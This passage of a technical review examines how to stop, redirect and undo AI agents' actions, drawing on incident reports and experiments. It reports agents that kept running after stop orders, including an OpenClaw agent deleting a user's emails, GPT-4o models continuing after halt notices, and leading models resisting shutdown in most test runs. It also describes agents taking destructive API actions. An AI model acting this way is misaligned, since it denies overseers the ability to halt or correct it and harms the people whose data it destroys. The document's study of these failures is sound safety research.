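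As with an idempotent refund function, the harness must also reuse the same key when it repeats an attempt. Khan suggests keys such as "refund" followed by the order number. With those keys, if the shop made two separate partial refunds on the same order in one run, SoundGate would block the second as a duplicate. SoundGate also keeps a separate list for each run, so it wouldn't detect a second run paying the same refund. The payment service would have to catch that.

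SoundGate works only if every effect passes through it, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. A single tool without the wrapper bypasses all the rules. Khan provides a program that searches the code for such tools, but it can miss some. A stronger measure is to have the operating system block all network connections except the one to SoundGate. A tool without the wrapper then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. This block worked with all five Python frameworks. Since the restricted process can reach only SoundGate, a real deployment would also need a relay outside that process to deliver the emails and payments that SoundGate releases. File changes and communication between programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

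In the PocketOS deletion, the agent sent a command directly to Railway's API. Wrappers around the tools PocketOS meant the agent to use would not have covered that command, but the stronger measure, a network restriction, would have.

A system that depends on SoundGate also stops acting when SoundGate is unavailable. Khan considers this the right choice for irreversible actions, though an outage would hold up every refund. SoundGate can't recall an action once it has released it.

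Khan also used mathematical proofs to check a model of SoundGate's rules, and compared the model with the actual code over 12 million random operations without finding a difference. Earlier checks had found two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. This is good evidence that SoundGate follows its rules, but it can't show that a particular company has connected every tool to it.

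Switching to a different kind of framework would solve only part of the problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records each completed piece of work so that it can recover from crashes. Temporal didn't repeat an effect when it resumed, but a parallel action still went ahead during a pause. Tools could also produce effects after a timeout, or after a cancellation if they didn't regularly check in with Temporal.

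### Testing a stop button

A stop function may pass its main test and still be unsound. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, with conditions to test for each. The central condition for the stop function is that no new tool call or model request begins after a stop. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed a test of this condition that used a script in place of the model. But it failed the item on stopping in a broader check, where an item fails if any tested part of it fails. Joshi lists two other conditions for a sound stop as either unresolved or known to be false.

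The central condition also covers only new work, so a command already running when someone pressed stop could finish without violating it, as the cancelled tools did in Khan's tests. Testers should therefore check for both new calls and late effects from old ones.

Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items and failed 14, and Joshi didn't test the other five. These figures describe one harness, assessed by the person who built it, so they don't show how common such faults are. The list is more useful as a source of test cases:

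- The harness discards a reply from the model, but a command that the reply started keeps running under an identifier the model never received.
- A stop leaves some tool calls without a recorded result, so the next turn starts from an incomplete history.
- The harness records an error as "completed", and the run looks successful afterwards.

Joshi recommends that a harness record exactly one reason why each turn ended, such as a normal finish, a stop, a spending limit or a failure. An engineer who sees in the trace that a person pressed stop, for example, knows to look for half-finished work.

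A tester could press stop on the refund agent while the model is writing, while the refund function is waiting for the payment service, and after the agent has passed a task to another agent. Each time, the tester should watch the payment system and outgoing mail for several minutes, because the harness may report that the agent has stopped before its last action takes effect.

### Coordinated shutdown of delegated work

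Agents that pass tasks to other agents are harder to stop. The public reports that Khan collected include complaints that a cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent, and one complaint that a nested LangGraph workflow did not respond to a cancellation. SoundGate doesn't solve this by itself, because it cancels one run at a time. If the refund agent's assistant has its own run identifier, someone has to cancel that run too.

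Perez argues that such systems need a coordinated shutdown, since different companies control the places where a halt is possible and no single halt covers them all. The order of the steps also matters. In a chemical plant, cutting the power abruptly can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators follow a written sequence. When an agent system stops, it leaves behind scheduled tasks and unfinished instructions, and a clean shutdown has to deal with each of them.

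In the Hugging Face attack, halting any one of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents involved would have achieved little. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The service the agents used to exchange messages was another place to intervene, but none of the legal instruments in Perez's survey covers it.

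None of them provides for a halt in several places at once, either. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. They would also have to preserve the model and its operating records. But the bill doesn't set an order for these measures, and it doesn't cover the servers, processors or power supply.

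There is little direct evidence of how much coordination would help. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where it would have been possible to stop an agent, people mostly lacked the technical means to do so. This supports building better stop functions, but it doesn't show how many incidents would have ended sooner with a halt in several places than with a halt in one.

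For a small system like the shop's, a shutdown plan could be fairly short:

1. Block the refund and email tools for the agent's run and for every run it has started. This works even if some of the agents keep going.
2. Cancel scheduled emails and queued tasks with the services that hold them.
3. Stop the harnesses, including those of the other agents, and then any remaining requests to the model.
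4. Save the traces before switching off a server.
5. Check the payment system and the mail provider for effects that occurred after the stop, and list earlier ones that need correcting.

The first step requires a record of which run started which, so the harness has to create it before anything goes wrong. Blocking every tool at once can also leave a refund paid but unconfirmed, so the plan needs a fallback of the kind Shavit and colleagues suggest, such as a prepared message the supervisor can send herself.

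## Telling a running agent to stop or change course

A supervisor who sees the refund agent emailing strangers will probably type "stop" into the chat rather than use a shutdown plan. The effect depends on whether the harness or the model acts on that word. In an enforced stop, the harness recognises the word as a command and can end the run regardless of what the model would have done. In a requested stop, the harness passes the word to the model as text, and the run ends only if the model responds by making no more tool calls.

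A requested stop can fail for three reasons:

- Non-delivery: the message is not in the model's input when the model produces its next tool call.
- Misunderstanding: the message is in the input, but the model treats it as data, doubts that the sender may stop the run, or misreads what it asks for.
- Unwillingness: the model's output identifies the message as an order to stop, and the model continues anyway. The word describes only this behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

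To the person watching, all three look the same, because the agent keeps going.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source agent software, which she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes a screenshot she shared. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began running commands to delete emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

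Yue blamed the lost instruction on compaction, in which a harness replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits in the model's context. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible but rests on her account alone. CoClaw's unsigned article *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs or developer analysis are public. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed something.

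The software's handling of messages is better documented. If a message consists only of a phrase on OpenClaw's stop list, the harness aborts the run. It treats any other message as ordinary. OpenClaw's documentation describes a setting that determines whether the harness holds an ordinary message until the run ends, passes it to the model during the run, or aborts the run. An earlier default held messages and delivered them together after the run. If Yue's installation used that default, her ordinary messages would not have reached the model while it was deleting emails.

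On 25 February, OpenClaw (2026) released a version with a longer list of stop phrases. The additions in the release notes include "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that", which match two of Yue's messages. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), the change was meant to catch emergency stop messages more reliably. The older version therefore probably treated both messages as ordinary text, although the notes don't describe its behaviour or mention Yue. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the listed phrases.

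If this inference is right, the stop messages failed before the model could act on them. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a text marked as AI-generated, instead describes an agent that ignored commands and deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

By July 2026, OpenClaw had changed its default. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the harness now tries to pass an ordinary message into the current run, but doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. The model sees the message after the tool's results and before its next decision. Messages now arrive sooner, but one that isn't on the stop list is still only a request. Replit, which makes a coding agent, has separate controls for stopping the current work, steering it and queuing a message for later. With a dedicated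 stop control, a frightened user doesn't have to find the right phrase to stop the agent.

### Halts delivered in the middle of a task

A stop message that arrives promptly still helps only if the model acts on it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Each combination of model, timing and channel had five runs, for a total of 20 per channel. In 20 other runs with no halt notice, the agents always finished the task.

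Munirathinam counted a run as stopped only if the agent issued no further commands, and separately measured acknowledgement, meaning whether the agent's final message mentioned the halt. A later experiment repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, delivering the stop instruction only through the command output.

| Models | Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
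| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Moving the notice into the conversation made the OpenAI models mention it every time, but it didn't make them stop. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task, and tended to mention the notice only afterwards. These commands only read data, so the agents may have been finishing up rather than defying the order. The measure can't distinguish between the two, but the notice explicitly ruled out further commands.

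An agent that ignores a halt notice in command output is harder to criticise, because attackers also plant instructions in tool results. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use such a notice to manipulate an agent. A model that treats all text from tools as data would resist this attack, but it would also ignore a genuine halt notice.

Munirathinam also tested notices that asked agents not to start work on a server. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 runs and Gemini in 11 of 20, whereas Gemini had complied more often in the halt test. How a model responds to a request not to start therefore doesn't predict how it responds to a request to stop. Munirathinam concludes that requests are weaker once work has begun, but this holds only for the OpenAI models. Gemini complied slightly more often during the task than before it, though the difference could be due to chance.

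In an enforced version, a program in the harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop before the model could respond. On a simulated task with six models, it ended all 120 runs that contained a halt notice and none of the 60 that didn't. The program always detects a notice that reaches it, so this result mainly confirms that it worked with each model's tool calls. When the same models had to respond to the notice themselves, only 28 of 120 runs stopped. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, stopped in at most 5 of its 20 runs. Current flagship models may respond differently, so a company has to test the model it uses.

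With the enforced version, anyone who can put the notice into a tool result can halt the agent. This version also blocks only new actions, so tools that are already running can still have the late effects Khan observed.

### Changing the goal with InterruptBench

Often a user wants the agent to carry on with a different goal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced a benchmark for this called InterruptBench. It covers three kinds of interruption, illustrated here with the shop:

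- An addition supplies a missing detail, such as "Send the confirmation to my work address."
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as "I meant the headphones, not the speaker."
- A retraction removes a requirement, such as "It doesn't have to go back on the same card."

The benchmark uses 165 web tasks on copies of sites such as a forum, a shop and a map service. For each task, a language model wrote an incomplete, mistaken or overly restrictive request and a later message that restored the original goal. The researchers checked that each message was necessary. To test an agent, they ran it on the altered request, then replayed its actions and inserted the message 60% of the way through. The agent continued from there without a reset.

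They scored success against the updated goal. If τᵢ is the number of actions that run i needs after the interruption to succeed, the success rate within k actions over N runs is

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, as it does for a run that never succeeds. The curves rose quickly for about ten actions and then flattened. The table gives the final rates, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message but faced the same scoring.

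| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

An agent can receive a new instruction and still fail to apply it correctly. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

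To measure efficiency, Zou and colleagues compared the number of actions and output tokens in runs with and without the message. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while the average token count rose by 38 for Qwen3 and 1,699 for Claude Haiku. These averages can mislead because an agent that gives up early looks efficient, so the researchers also grouped pairs of runs by outcome. Claude Haiku used 2,624 more tokens when both runs failed but 188 fewer when both succeeded, so the extra tokens went mostly into runs that failed anyway.

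The success rates don't show how much interruptions hurt performance, because Zou and colleagues don't report how often agents succeed when they have the complete, correct request from the start. An agent that fails 45% of the time after an addition might fail nearly as often without the interruption. The retraction results are even weaker evidence. The tasks were meant to require the retraction, but Claude Opus succeeded on 50 of 165 without receiving it.

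Tests with several messages have a similar problem, because each message supplied information that the task required. Claude Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 42% with three, which shows that agents can use late information but doesn't show that interruptions are harmless.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

InterruptBench inserts messages between actions, but a user may also want to intervene while a model is still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues studied this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025), using mathematics and programming problems without tools. They cut off the written reasoning of open models, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length. They then forced an answer, asked the model to hurry, or changed the problem.

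Each intervention had a characteristic failure:

- When the researchers closed the reasoning section, models often continued reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. On programming problems, some of the reasoning moved into code comments.
- When asked to hurry, models sometimes gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic.
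- When the problem changed late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. Models often questioned whether the correction was right and continued with the old version. This self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors after updates made 30% of the way through.

The overlong answers were possible because closing the reasoning section ended one part of the output but not the model's generation of text.

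Self-doubt arises mainly because the model doesn't recognize that an update has the user's authority. Wu and colleagues added a sentence, in the model's voice, stating that the user had provided the update and that the model had verified this. The drop disappeared on the easier mathematics problems but only shrank on harder mathematics and programming problems. The researchers normally inserted updates into the model's own reasoning, where a user's words don't usually appear, so clearly marking the sender may matter less in an ordinary conversation. They also used fairly small models, because commercial services don't let researchers intervene in the reasoning.

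### The dispute over shutdown resistance

An agent might also interfere with an enforced stop. Schlatter and colleagues reported that several leading models did this in tests where a shutdown would have interrupted their task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the 13 models resisted in 88–95% of runs. Some researchers use such findings to argue that people might be unable to shut down a dangerous AI system. Schlatter and colleagues conclude more narrowly that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance can be difficult to remove.

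Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction said shutdown took priority over the current task, and to 2% when it said shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Munirathinam cites a maximum of 97% from the same research, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so the two summaries may draw on different versions or conditions.

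Thorstad gives four reasons why these results don't show that an agent would be hard to stop before it caused a catastrophe. The tests involved no serious harm, they covered only one task, most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction came from one model, and the instructions were unclear. The models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Thorstad cites tests by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in which clearer instructions, or a reason for the shutdown, eliminated resistance in three leading models.

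Ambiguity probably explains much of the resistance, since clearer wording reduced it sharply. It doesn't explain all of it, because Grok 4 mostly continued to resist after the instruction specified which goal came first. Someone trying to stop a mass deletion also has no time to write a careful explanation. Developers can put the general rule in the agent's standing instructions, but the OpenClaw case suggests that a harness may lose such text. An enforced stop also needs to be somewhere the agent can't alter it.

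### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) concerns what an agent learns from being stopped repeatedly. In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person stops the robot and takes it inside. This makes the robot miss the larger reward, so it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

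Whether an agent has this property can depend on its learning rule. Suppose an action earns a reward r and leads to a state s′. Let Q(s′, a) be the estimated value of taking action a there, and let γ be the weight given to future rewards. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the value of the original action towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

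Here a′ is the action that actually comes next. If a person forces that action, Sarsa includes the interruption in its estimate, while Q-learning still uses the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

Their definition assumes that the interruption works, whereas Munirathinam tested whether finished models comply with a request. An agent could meet the definition and still fail that test, or the reverse. If the refund agent's developer rewarded it for each completed refund, and supervisors often stopped large ones, training could teach it to issue large refunds before anyone checked them. Testing whether it obeys the word "stop" might not reveal this.

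More recently, researchers have trained agents to have no preference about how long a run lasts. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) with agents that collect coins in simple grid puzzles and can delay their own shutdown. Training rewards an agent for making short and long runs equally likely and for doing well at whichever length occurs, and the agents came close to the best possible scores on both. Thorstad objects that this indifference reduces how much an agent collects. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an indifferent agent averages 5.5, although it could collect ten every time.

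### Measurements that separate the causes

A tester can't tell from the stopping rate alone why an agent didn't stop. The table lists measurements that help distinguish the three causes.

| Measurement | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Full input of each model call after the message was sent | Message absent before the next tool call | Non-delivery |
| Stopping rate with clearer wording or a confirmed sender, with delivery unchanged | Rate rises | Misunderstanding |
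| Model's output after a clear, delivered message | Recognises an order to stop, then continues | Unwillingness |

Suppose the shop sends "stop" in 100 test runs and the agent continues in 60. The recorded inputs show that the message arrived too late in 15 of those, which leaves 45 failures among the 85 runs where it arrived in time. The shop then repeats the test with a message that names the supervisor and forbids further tool calls. If the agent continues in only 10 of 85 runs where this message arrives in time, unclear wording probably caused about 35 of the 45 failures. The remaining 10 are an upper estimate of how often the agent was unwilling to stop, since an even clearer message might have stopped it in some of those runs.

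Acknowledgement alone is weak evidence, because a model may register a message without mentioning it. A scoring program can also produce false positives. An early version of Munirathinam's program counted the word "recuse" as an acknowledgement, although it was part of the test account's name. The error came to light when a run without a halt was scored as an acknowledgement. Runs with a harmless message of similar length would be another useful control, because any interruption might change what an agent does next.

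Testers can also vary how much work is left when they tell the agent to stop. If an agent stops near the end of a task but not near the beginning, the amount of work left is a plausible explanation. Munirathinam's halts came after the first or second command of a short task, which is too narrow a range to test this.

In Yue's case, the inputs to the model between 6:00 and 6:03 pm would show whether her messages ever reached it.

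## Which actions can be undone

A late stop does less harm if someone can undo what the agent has already done. Yue could have moved archived emails back to her inbox, but nobody can take the refund agent's stray email back from the friend who received it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide the actions that change something outside the agent into three groups:

- A reversible action has an exact inverse. If the shop's agent puts an order on hold, releasing the order restores the previous state. In general, an action a is reversible if there is an action a⁻¹ such that doing a and then a⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing.
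- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one with a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of a file belongs here.

A harness can remove the last ten steps from the model's context, but that doesn't recall an email the agent sent in one of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that such effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems where they occur. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

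Compensation is also an action, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it can fail and may not reverse every consequence. Whether the result is acceptable depends on who judges it. Zhai and colleagues judge it by the user's current instructions, so in this case the shop decides. An apology for the stray email might satisfy the shop but not the buyer whose home address the friend now has.

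### The same call in different systems

A tool's name doesn't show which group a call belongs to. In Amazon's storage service S3, for example, a DeleteObject request can have three results, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*. If the storage bucket keeps old versions, the request only adds a marker that hides the file, and removing the marker brings the file back. If the bucket doesn't keep old versions, the request deletes the file permanently. A request that names a particular version permanently deletes that version, even in a bucket that keeps old ones. The group therefore depends on the bucket's settings and the request's arguments. It can also depend on how the call is made, as with Railway's undo window, which covered its dashboard but not its API.

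Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be compensated. Zhai and colleagues say it can, because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists a sent email among the effects that no system can compensate. Both views can be right, depending on what was wrong with the email. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date that the shop gave a customer, but it can't make the friend forget the price of her present. If the mail tool held every message for ten minutes before its commit point, even the stray email would be reversible during that time.

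A refund usually compensates for a payment without reversing it. Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $80 twice and refunds the second payment. Her balance is right again, but she was without the money for several days and may have paid an overdraft fee. A refund the shop didn't owe is harder to correct, because the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get the money back.

Restoring the visible state may not be enough to undo an action. If an agent puts an access token in a public code repository and removes it a minute later, the files can be exactly as they were, but someone may have copied the token. The shop can revoke the token to prevent further use, but that doesn't undo what anyone has already done with it. If the agent had published customers' addresses instead, the shop couldn't revoke them.

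### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn these distinctions into five classes that software can assign before a tool call runs.

| Class | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact previous state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
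| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted state at a limited, known cost | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing customer data to a stranger |

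R1 requires that a complete record of the previous state exists, that the agent already has the authority to restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet the first condition but not the other two.

The software assigns a class by first looking up the tool in a registry, which gives a base class for the tool's broadest effect. It then checks the call's arguments against a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. A rule may lower the class only for a narrowly defined safe form of the call. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't automatically R0, because it may call a function that changes something. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. An unknown tool gets R4 unless a trusted server describes it through MCP's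 annotations, such as "read-only" or "destructive".

A company can lower a class by giving a reason, for example that it saves a copy of each file before editing it. The software must then receive confirmation of the copy before every call. Otherwise, the original class applies. Nobody can lower the class of a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks, but the expected classes came from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows them. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

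The overall match of 51% understates agreement across the registry because the sample included every tool from the two rarest classes. Weighting the results by class size gives about 74%. The result for R1 is more worrying because R1 is the only class in which the scheme lets an agent change something without asking or using an approved budget. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as R1 (restorable), Sufi rated only one restorable, 15 compensable, 10 hard to recover and five irreversible.

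Some of these disagreements are about whether to count incidental effects, such as an automatic notification when a record changes. Others concern facts that an experiment can settle. The registry calls a git commit restorable. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the undo procedure, it restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit, but after a commit that completed a merge, it lost git's record that a merge was in progress. Their tests of closing browser tabs with unsaved text gave results too varied for "close tab" to have a single class. Reopening the tab restored the text in plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored the text in a rich-text editor.

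### How POLAR scores an action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score instead of assigning a fixed class. Before each call that would change something, the program searches for a sequence of tools that could undo the change. A person describes in advance how the tools are related, and the program combines these descriptions with the current state of the database. The table shows the five relations. The anchor weight w is the person's confidence in the description, and the loss weight l is how much a compensation fails to recover. Both lie between 0 and 1.

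| Relation | Example in the shop | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Releasing an order undoes a hold | w |
| Reversible under a condition | The agent can change a delivery address back until dispatch | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Cancelling a courier costs a fee | w × (1 − l) |
| Irreversible consumption | The agent redeems a single-use voucher | 0 |
| External side effect | An email leaves the shop | 0 |

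If the anchor weight for cancelling the courier is 1 and the loss weight is 0.1, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9. For a recovery path π made up of several steps u, POLAR calculates two numbers:

gate(π) = min φ(u)

loss(π) = Σ (1 − φ(u)) × l(u)

Suppose the agent's plan is to put an order on hold and book a courier. Undoing this means cancelling the courier, which has a score of 0.9, and releasing the order, which has a score of 1. The gate value is the lower of the two, 0.9, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the calls may go ahead. The cumulative loss is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.01. If the plan also included sending an email, the gate value would fall to 0 and POLAR would block the plan.

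POLAR uses the cumulative loss only to choose among recovery paths that have already passed the gate. If a second courier service had a loss weight of 0.2, cancelling through it would score 0.8 and also pass, but its loss would be 0.04, so POLAR would prefer the first path.

The score combines how much a recovery path restores with how sure the person was about it. A value of 0.9 can mean a compensation they were certain of that loses 10%, or an exact inverse they were only 90% sure about. POLAR also doesn't test the recovery path, so an approved path may not work.

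Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a critic model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the run so far and judged each proposed change in two stages. They used six agent models on three sets of τ²-bench tasks and attempted 150 runs for each combination. The table shows the benchmark's reward, from 0 to 1, averaged over the six agents.

| Tasks | No safety check | Model as critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
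| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

POLAR did better than the critic with all six agents on airline tasks, but with only one of the six on retail and one on telecom. No single agent's airline difference exceeds two standard errors. In retail, POLAR was clearly worse with the two strongest agents. The tools it blocked most often in retail were for returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

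The comparison doesn't show whether a model can judge reversibility as well as POLAR can, because the critic is based on InferAct, a method for judging whether an action fits the user's intent. Kang and colleagues include a simpler prompt that asks a model to answer "reversible" or "irreversible", but they don't use it for their main results. The reward also measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

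Another of their experiments raises doubt about the airline gain. With one agent, they switched off every relation except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR then blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same experiment. The whole improvement may therefore come from refusing changes in general rather than from searching for a way to undo them. POLAR's clearer advantage is that each refusal comes with a reason a person can inspect, such as a missing inverse.

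### Relative reachability

An earlier account from reinforcement learning doesn't need a label for each tool. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure an action's cost by the states that the agent could have reached without it but can no longer reach. They subtract this cost from the agent's reward, multiplied by a factor β:

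total reward = r − β × d.

A robot penalized for breaking things will walk around a vase if it can, because the penalty outweighs the few steps saved, but it will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, from 0 for impossible to 1. Let sₜ be the current state, s′ₜ the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at its last step, and |S| the number of possible states. The cost is

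d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where the sum covers every possible state s. Suppose a folder holds three files, each of which can be present or deleted, so there are eight possible states. With all three files present, the agent can reach all eight. If it permanently deletes one, it can reach only four, and d = 4/8 = 0.5. If it deletes two at once, it can reach only two, and d = 6/8 = 0.75. If it can restore deleted files at any time, and R doesn't depend on the number of steps, d = 0. A simpler measure that asks only whether the agent can return to the old state would give the maximum penalty of 1 for one lost file or two.

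The comparison with doing nothing for one step avoids two kinds of bad behaviour. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to prevent other people's changes. In one test, such an agent took a dish off a conveyor belt so that a person couldn't eat it. If the agent instead compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, such an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues' version avoided both problems in these small grid worlds.

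The method is much harder to apply in software environments. Its exact form needs the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator that shows what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues say it isn't tractable beyond grid worlds. A folder with 1,000 files has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, counting only whether each file exists. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so losing a temporary file is penalised as much as losing the customer list unless someone adds weights. The method could penalise the stray email only if the state included what the friend knows, which no simulator of the shop's database contains.

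Later work tries to learn reversibility from examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of observations. For example, whole eggs appear before broken ones but never after.

### When a service changes

Fixed labels can go out of date. In March 2024, Google turned on "soft delete" for all new and existing buckets in its storage service, as Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains. Deletions that had normally been permanent could now be undone for seven days. From 28 August 2024, Instaclustr, which manages buckets for its customers, switched the feature off in all its existing buckets to save storage costs, so deletions in them were normally permanent again within six months of Google's change.

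If an action is still labeled "irreversible" after the service adds an undo, people get needless questions. If it is still labeled "reversible" after someone has switched off the undo, they lose a protection without warning. A wrong label can also affect the agent's behavior. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated tests in which tools returned incomplete results, this time describing the action with a reversible verb. In one version of the tests, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than before. Agents also don't reliably take extra care with irreversible actions. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), they took no extra care about repeating an email or a comment after a fault had left it unclear whether the first attempt had worked.

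The harness can reduce this risk by reading the relevant setting just before each deletion instead of relying on a stored label. It may still be wrong briefly, because changes to Google's setting take up to 30 seconds to apply everywhere. Documentation is less reliable than reading the setting. According to one version of Google Cloud's *soft delete* page, customers can't use the feature to recover buckets after deleting the whole project, while another version describes a limited period in which the buckets survive. For important data, the shop should try a restoration in a test project.

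### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

The other objection is that a series of reversible actions can do permanent damage. For example, an agent could set the soft-delete period to zero and then delete a file. Someone can change the setting back, and the registry lists the deleted file as recoverable for seven days, but with the period at zero the file is permanently lost. If the agent had deleted the file first, it would have stayed recoverable, because Google applies a new setting only to later deletions.

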